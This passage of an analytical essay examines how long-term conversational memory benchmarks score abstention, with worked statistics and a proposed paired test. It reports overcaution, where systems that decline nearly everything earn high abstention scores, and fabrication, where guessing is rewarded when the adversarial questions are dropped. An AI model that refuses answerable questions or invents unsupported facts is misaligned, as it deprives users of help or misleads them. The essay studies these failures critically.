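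LoCoMo, the source of much of the evidence so far, does contain such questions. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. Pairs of language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, talked to each other over as many as 35 sessions, and human annotators edited the conversations for consistency. The released version has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. According to *MemMark* (2026), 841 of the questions need evidence from one session, 282 combine several sessions, 321 concern time and 96 also need general knowledge.

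The remaining 446 questions are adversarial, meaning that the conversation doesn't contain the answer and the assistant should say so. Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, point out that these questions often closely resemble something a speaker did say. "What am I allergic to?" is misleading in the same way when the history contains only Mara's allergy. Maharana and colleagues found that models given long stretches of conversation did poorly on these questions because they hallucinated.

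The original scoring gives a reply full marks if it contains "no information available" and zero otherwise. Earlier studies also turned the adversarial questions into multiple choice, which may alert a model that declining is an option. Terranova and colleagues used the same prompt for every question.

### Why most papers leave them out

Recent studies often leave out the adversarial questions and use only the remaining 1,540. Bao and colleagues used this subset to compare plain search with twelve memory systems, and Yuan and colleagues used it to compare storage with retrieval. Neither comparison shows how often a system invents an answer when there is none to find.

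Many papers just follow precedent. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) refers to prior research, *ENGRAM* (2025) to common practice, and *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) to "the canonical protocol". *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (both October 2026) give much the same reason. *AMA* (2026) describes its 1,540 questions without mentioning the questions it leaves out.

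The precedent for leaving out LoCoMo's adversarial questions is weak. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a critique of memory benchmarks, quotes a co-founder of Mem0 as writing that LoCoMo "explicitly requires evaluation only on Categories 1–4", but Maharana and colleagues list adversarial questions among the test's five question types.

*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives another reason, the lack of an answer key. The data file has no ordinary answer for these questions, although the right behaviour is clear enough. This gap led to a scoring mistake in AutoMem, a memory system. Its developers discovered that their software had scored 100% because it compared replies with an empty answer, which always matched. With a model judge, the score was 95.74%.

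*SAGE* (2026) and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) exclude the adversarial questions, which test abstention, because the papers study how systems write or reconstruct memories. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) also treats these questions as outside the standard comparison. Excluding them is reasonable for a narrow study of storage or search. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of compressed memories, raises the best objection to the questions. It keeps them out of its main score because the marking rule "rewards content removal", so a system that deleted everything would get full marks on them.

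But leaving the questions out rewards guessing, the opposite fault, which Kalai and colleagues warned about. Developers who tune their systems on the remaining 1,540 questions are choosing the version that guesses best.

A few others keep the adversarial questions. EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, part of a testing toolkit, runs all 1,986 questions with the original scoring. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) includes all 446 adversarial ones, on the principle that nobody should drop a category because they did badly on it. But it treats them as ordinary questions with answers such as "self-care is important". These phrases probably come from a separate "adversarial answer" field in LoCoMo's data file. If so, the paper counted the trap answers as correct and the proper refusals as wrong.

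### What a high abstention score is worth

An assistant that always replied "no information available" would get full marks on the adversarial questions and none on the rest. Terranova and colleagues show how a real system can move toward this behavior. With an ordinary search, GPT-4o mini declined 84.3% of the adversarial questions. After they had the model revise its own instructions based on its marks on the first conversation, it declined 93.1%, but its marks on the other four types of question fell by roughly half.

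With Qwen2.5-7B, one set-up scored 95.6% on the adversarial questions, which test abstention, but 5 to 18 points out of 100 on the other types. Those low scores are partly due to the marking, which counts words shared with the expected answer and so penalises correct paraphrases. Even so, the assistant would be of little use, yet its abstention score alone would make it look excellent.

*Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, April 2026) reports the most striking abstention score, 99.6% on the adversarial questions, and an overall memory accuracy of 94.4%. Its system turns a conversation into a profile of each speaker, divided into areas such as biography, preferences and social circle. GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and judged the answers.

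Gadzhiev and Kislov ran four simpler methods on the same 1,813 questions, of which 442 were adversarial. Subtracting the adversarial results from the overall scores gives the approximate accuracy on the 1,371 questions that had an answer.

| Method | Adversarial questions | Questions with an answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthius-Mem | 99.6% | 93% | 94.4% |
| Full-history reading | 87.8% | 85% | 85.5% |
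| Search returning three sessions | 95.9% | 45% | 57.7% |
| Last 20 turns only | 96.5% | 10% | 31.3% |
| Running summary | 97.7% | 5% | 27.9% |
| Always declining | 100% | 0% | 24.4% |

The running summary beat reading the full history by ten points on the adversarial questions, although it could answer only about 5% of the ordinary ones. Gadzhiev and Kislov call such scores trivial. Synthius-Mem's result means more because the system also answered about 93% of the ordinary questions, so it can't have been refusing everything.

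Synthius-Mem's lead over other systems is less certain. The Synthius-Mem paper compares the system's 94.4% with MemMachine's 91.7%, which excludes the adversarial questions. Without those questions, Synthius-Mem's lead shrinks to about one point, and the two systems had different judges. The paper also compares Synthius-Mem with a human score of 87.9, but that score counts shared words, a measure the paper rejects for its own system. It describes the 1,813 questions it used as the full data set, which has 173 more.

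Some of the category comparisons also look wrong. *Goal-Directed Search* documents that the LoCoMo paper lists its question categories in a different order from the numbering in its data. The baselines' category scores are roughly consistent with their overall scores only if their labels follow the paper's order. With the labels corrected, full-history reading scored 86.0% on questions about time instead of 35.7%, close to Synthius-Mem's 89.3%.

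Gadzhiev and Kislov argue that Synthius-Mem declines so reliably because it stores only facts with evidence, so an empty search means that the user never gave the fact. This inference is weaker for passing details, which the system deliberately discards. It answered only 57.7% of the questions about them, against 98.6% for central facts about a person. If every error was a lost fact and a fifth of questions concern undisclosed facts, the earlier formula for an empty search gives about a 95% chance that the user never gave the fact when it is central, but only 37% when it is a passing detail. A remark about Mara's peanuts while planning a dinner could easily count as a passing detail.

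### How much thirty questions can show

LongMemEval includes abstention questions in its main score, but they make up only 30 of its 500 questions. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) points out that a system that never abstained could still score 94%.

With so few questions, luck can strongly affect the score. A system that gets 27 of 30 right scores 90%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 74% to 97%. Even a system that gets all 30 right could have a true error rate of nearly 10%. The table gives the interval for a 90% score on four benchmarks.

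| Benchmark | Questions to decline | Share of all questions | 95% interval for a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 30 | 6% | 74% to 97% |
| BEAM | 200 | 10% | 85% to 93% |
| LoCoMo | 446 | 22% | 87% to 92% |
| HaluMem, undisclosed details only | 828 | 24% | 88% to 92% |

These intervals assume that the questions are independent. In practice, a system that confuses the two speakers in one conversation may fail many questions about it. If n questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

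**n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

independent questions. LoCoMo has about 45 adversarial questions per conversation. If ρ were 0.1, its 446 questions would be worth only about 83.

The grading of single questions can also be debatable. The memory system Hindsight's replies to each LongMemEval question are public. One question asks what the user baked for an uncle's birthday, when the user had mentioned baking only for a niece. Hindsight replied that it had no record of the uncle's party and mentioned the niece's cake, which is about as good as a reply can be. Another asks how many engineers the user leads in a new role as "Software Engineer Manager". Hindsight answered that the user leads five engineers as a "Senior Software Engineer". The judge marked this wrong because the user had never mentioned a manager's job, but the reply used the correct title, so a user might consider it helpful. That one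 decision changes the abstention score by 3.3 points.

*GRAVITY* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system's overall score can rise while its rate of correct abstention falls. GRAVITY gives the answering model notes on people, events and topics, in addition to what a memory system has retrieved. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the overall LongMemEval score of a memory system called LightMem from 68.8% to 72.6%, about 19 more questions right, but correct abstentions fell from 60.0% to 53.3%.

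That fall, from 18 correct replies to 16, is too small to show whether better recall makes a model less willing to decline. Even if those were the only two replies that changed, two random changes would go in the same direction half the time. GRAVITY used only the 1,540 ordinary questions from LoCoMo, so its results on that test can't show this either.

BEAM, introduced in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), makes such a change easier to detect. It has two abstention questions for each of its 100 conversations, which run from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. A fall of 6.7 points would therefore mean about 13 of 200 replies, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The advantage shrinks when researchers report each conversation length separately, because each of the four lengths has an average of only 50 abstention questions.

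A model drafted BEAM's abstention questions from the plan for each conversation, and a person then chose the valid ones. This check matters because the finished conversation may contain details missing from the plan. BEAM's scoring also differs from LongMemEval's. A model judge gives each required point in the reply 0, 0.5 or 1, so the abstention score is an average of marks and doesn't translate directly into a number of fabrications.

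### Errors in the answer key and the judge

A larger sample doesn't correct errors in the answer key. In *We audited LoCoMo*, Penfield Labs (2026) found 99 faulty answers among the benchmark's 1,540 ordinary questions, or 6.4%. A perfect system would therefore score about 93.6%. The audit lists all 99 errors and includes the scripts, so other researchers can check it.

In one question, the answer key gives "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker wrote only "this beauty", and the caption of the attached picture mentions a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search terms used to find the picture. A system could get this question right only by guessing, so a careful one would be marked wrong. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that correctly tracks who said what scores lower on them than one that confuses the speakers.

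Penfield Labs also tested the model judge, GPT-4o mini, with the prompts used in published evaluations. For every question, they generated a deliberately wrong answer that stayed on topic but was vague and missed every specific detail. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers. When an answer contained a definite error, such as a wrong name or date, the judge caught it about 89% of the time.

So this judge would probably reject "walnuts" as Mara's allergy but might well accept "Mara has to be careful about some foods". It accepts fabrications far less often than the 63% suggests. Its leniency towards vague answers causes a different problem, because a model that can't recall the fact can score with a vague answer but gets nothing for saying it can't recall. The audit did not cover the adversarial questions, and Synthius-Mem's evaluation used a different judge and marking rules.

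In *Proposal*, a follow-up article, Penfield Labs adds that 56% of the comparisons between systems within a LoCoMo category are indistinguishable from noise.

Even a good judge can measure rare errors poorly. Suppose a system fabricates on 10 of 1,000 unanswerable questions, and the judge misclassifies 3% of replies in either direction. It would catch nearly all 10 fabrications but also flag about 30 correct refusals, so the measured fabrication rate would be about 4% instead of 1%. A 3% error rate is realistic for a good judge. In Zhang and Ma's study, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three human markers on 96.7% of 300 right-or-wrong decisions. A second model agreed with GPT-4o mini on only 87.8% of the whole set, and Spencer's second judge disagreed with the first about as often. People therefore need to read the replies that a judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

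### Not knowing, refusing to share, and getting it wrong

An assistant may leave out a requested fact because it doesn't know it or because it judges that it shouldn't share it. Zhang and Ma built MemArena to distinguish the two cases. They simulated 50 people sharing a world for 15 days, each with an assistant that knows only what its owner took part in or witnessed. One set of questions comes from people other than the assistant's owner. For example, Bob asks Charlie's assistant what Alice said about her medical appointment, and the assistant must decide whether it may tell him.

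A model judge gives each reply one of five labels: the correct fact, a wrong fact, "don't know", a refusal to share, or something else. Only the correct fact counts as a success when Bob has permission to know it, and any other label counts as a success when he doesn't. The final score combines the success rates for both cases so that an assistant that always refuses or always tells gets zero.

The labels helped show that the assistants kept secrets mainly because they couldn't find them. When Bob had no permission, the ordinary memory set-ups revealed the fact in at most 19% of cases. Of the replies that kept the secret, 71.9% were "don't know", 27.5% were off topic or wrong, and only 0.6% were refusals on grounds of permission. When Zhang and Ma gave the models the right sessions, the models revealed the protected fact in 75% to 99% of cases.

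The combined score counts some fabrications as privacy successes. If the assistant invents a diagnosis for Alice, the reply counts as a success because it reveals nothing true. A test of fabrication would need to report wrong facts separately, which the five labels make possible.

MemArena tests abstention with a separate set of questions, for which it doesn't use the five labels. It pairs questions about real remarks with questions about details that nobody gave. For example, if Alice mentioned the time of her appointment but not its cost, the assistant should give the time and decline to state a cost. An assistant that always declines fails every question about a real remark.

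An assistant that declines almost every question can still do well on a score that averages two groups of questions, such as MemArena's trust score, which is the mean of the abstention and permission scores. Three Qwen3 models with no memory system all scored 29.4 for trust, and each answered fewer than one in five reasoning questions correctly. Identical scores from models of such different sizes suggest that all three were declining almost everything. With a keyword search, the largest model scored only 26.3 for trust, although it answered more than twice as many reasoning questions correctly. These are small open models, so their scores are a poor guide to how the leading assistants would do.

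### A test that would separate the two kinds of error

A fairer test would ask the same question about two versions of a history, one that contains the remark about Mara's allergy and one without the remark or any later trace of it. The system would build its memory from scratch for the second version. It would pass the pair only if it answered "peanuts" with the first version and declined with the second, so a system that always guessed or always declined would score about zero. Because the question is worded identically both times, the model can't tell from its style whether it is answerable. The test should also include some pairs like MemArena's, since a question about a missing detail of a familiar topic is more likely to draw a made-up answer.

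The results should appear as counts, with questions that have an answer kept apart from those that don't.

| Reply | The history has the answer | The history lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right detail | Right answer | – |
| Gives a wrong or unsupported detail | False answer | False answer |
| Declines | Mistaken refusal | Correct refusal |
| Stays vague | Vague reply | Vague reply |

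Readers could then apply whatever penalty for a false answer suits their purpose. If the questions include other people's secrets, refusals to share them should be reported in a separate row. If the history lacks the detail asked for, a guess should be counted as a false answer even if it happens to be true.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fabricates answers to fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions, researchers would need to test it on about 300 independent ones and find no fabrications. For a given number of questions, the estimate is more precise with many users and a few questions about each than with few users and many questions about each. If the correlation between questions about the same person is 0.1, 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 526 independent ones when they come from 100 users, but only about 92 when they come from ten.

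The users should be real people who have talked to an assistant for at least six months. Simulated conversations differ from real ones even in simple ways. Zhang and Ma found that MemArena's messages were about three times as long as those in real messaging and about four times as likely to contain a question. Real users may also change their minds without saying so.

Each volunteer would write questions they might actually ask, including some about things they believe they never mentioned. People forget what they have told an assistant, so someone has to search the complete record before labeling a question unanswerable. Volunteers could do this themselves with a search tool, and with their permission a second person could check a sample. The conversations could then stay in the volunteers' accounts, and researchers would receive only the labels and counts.
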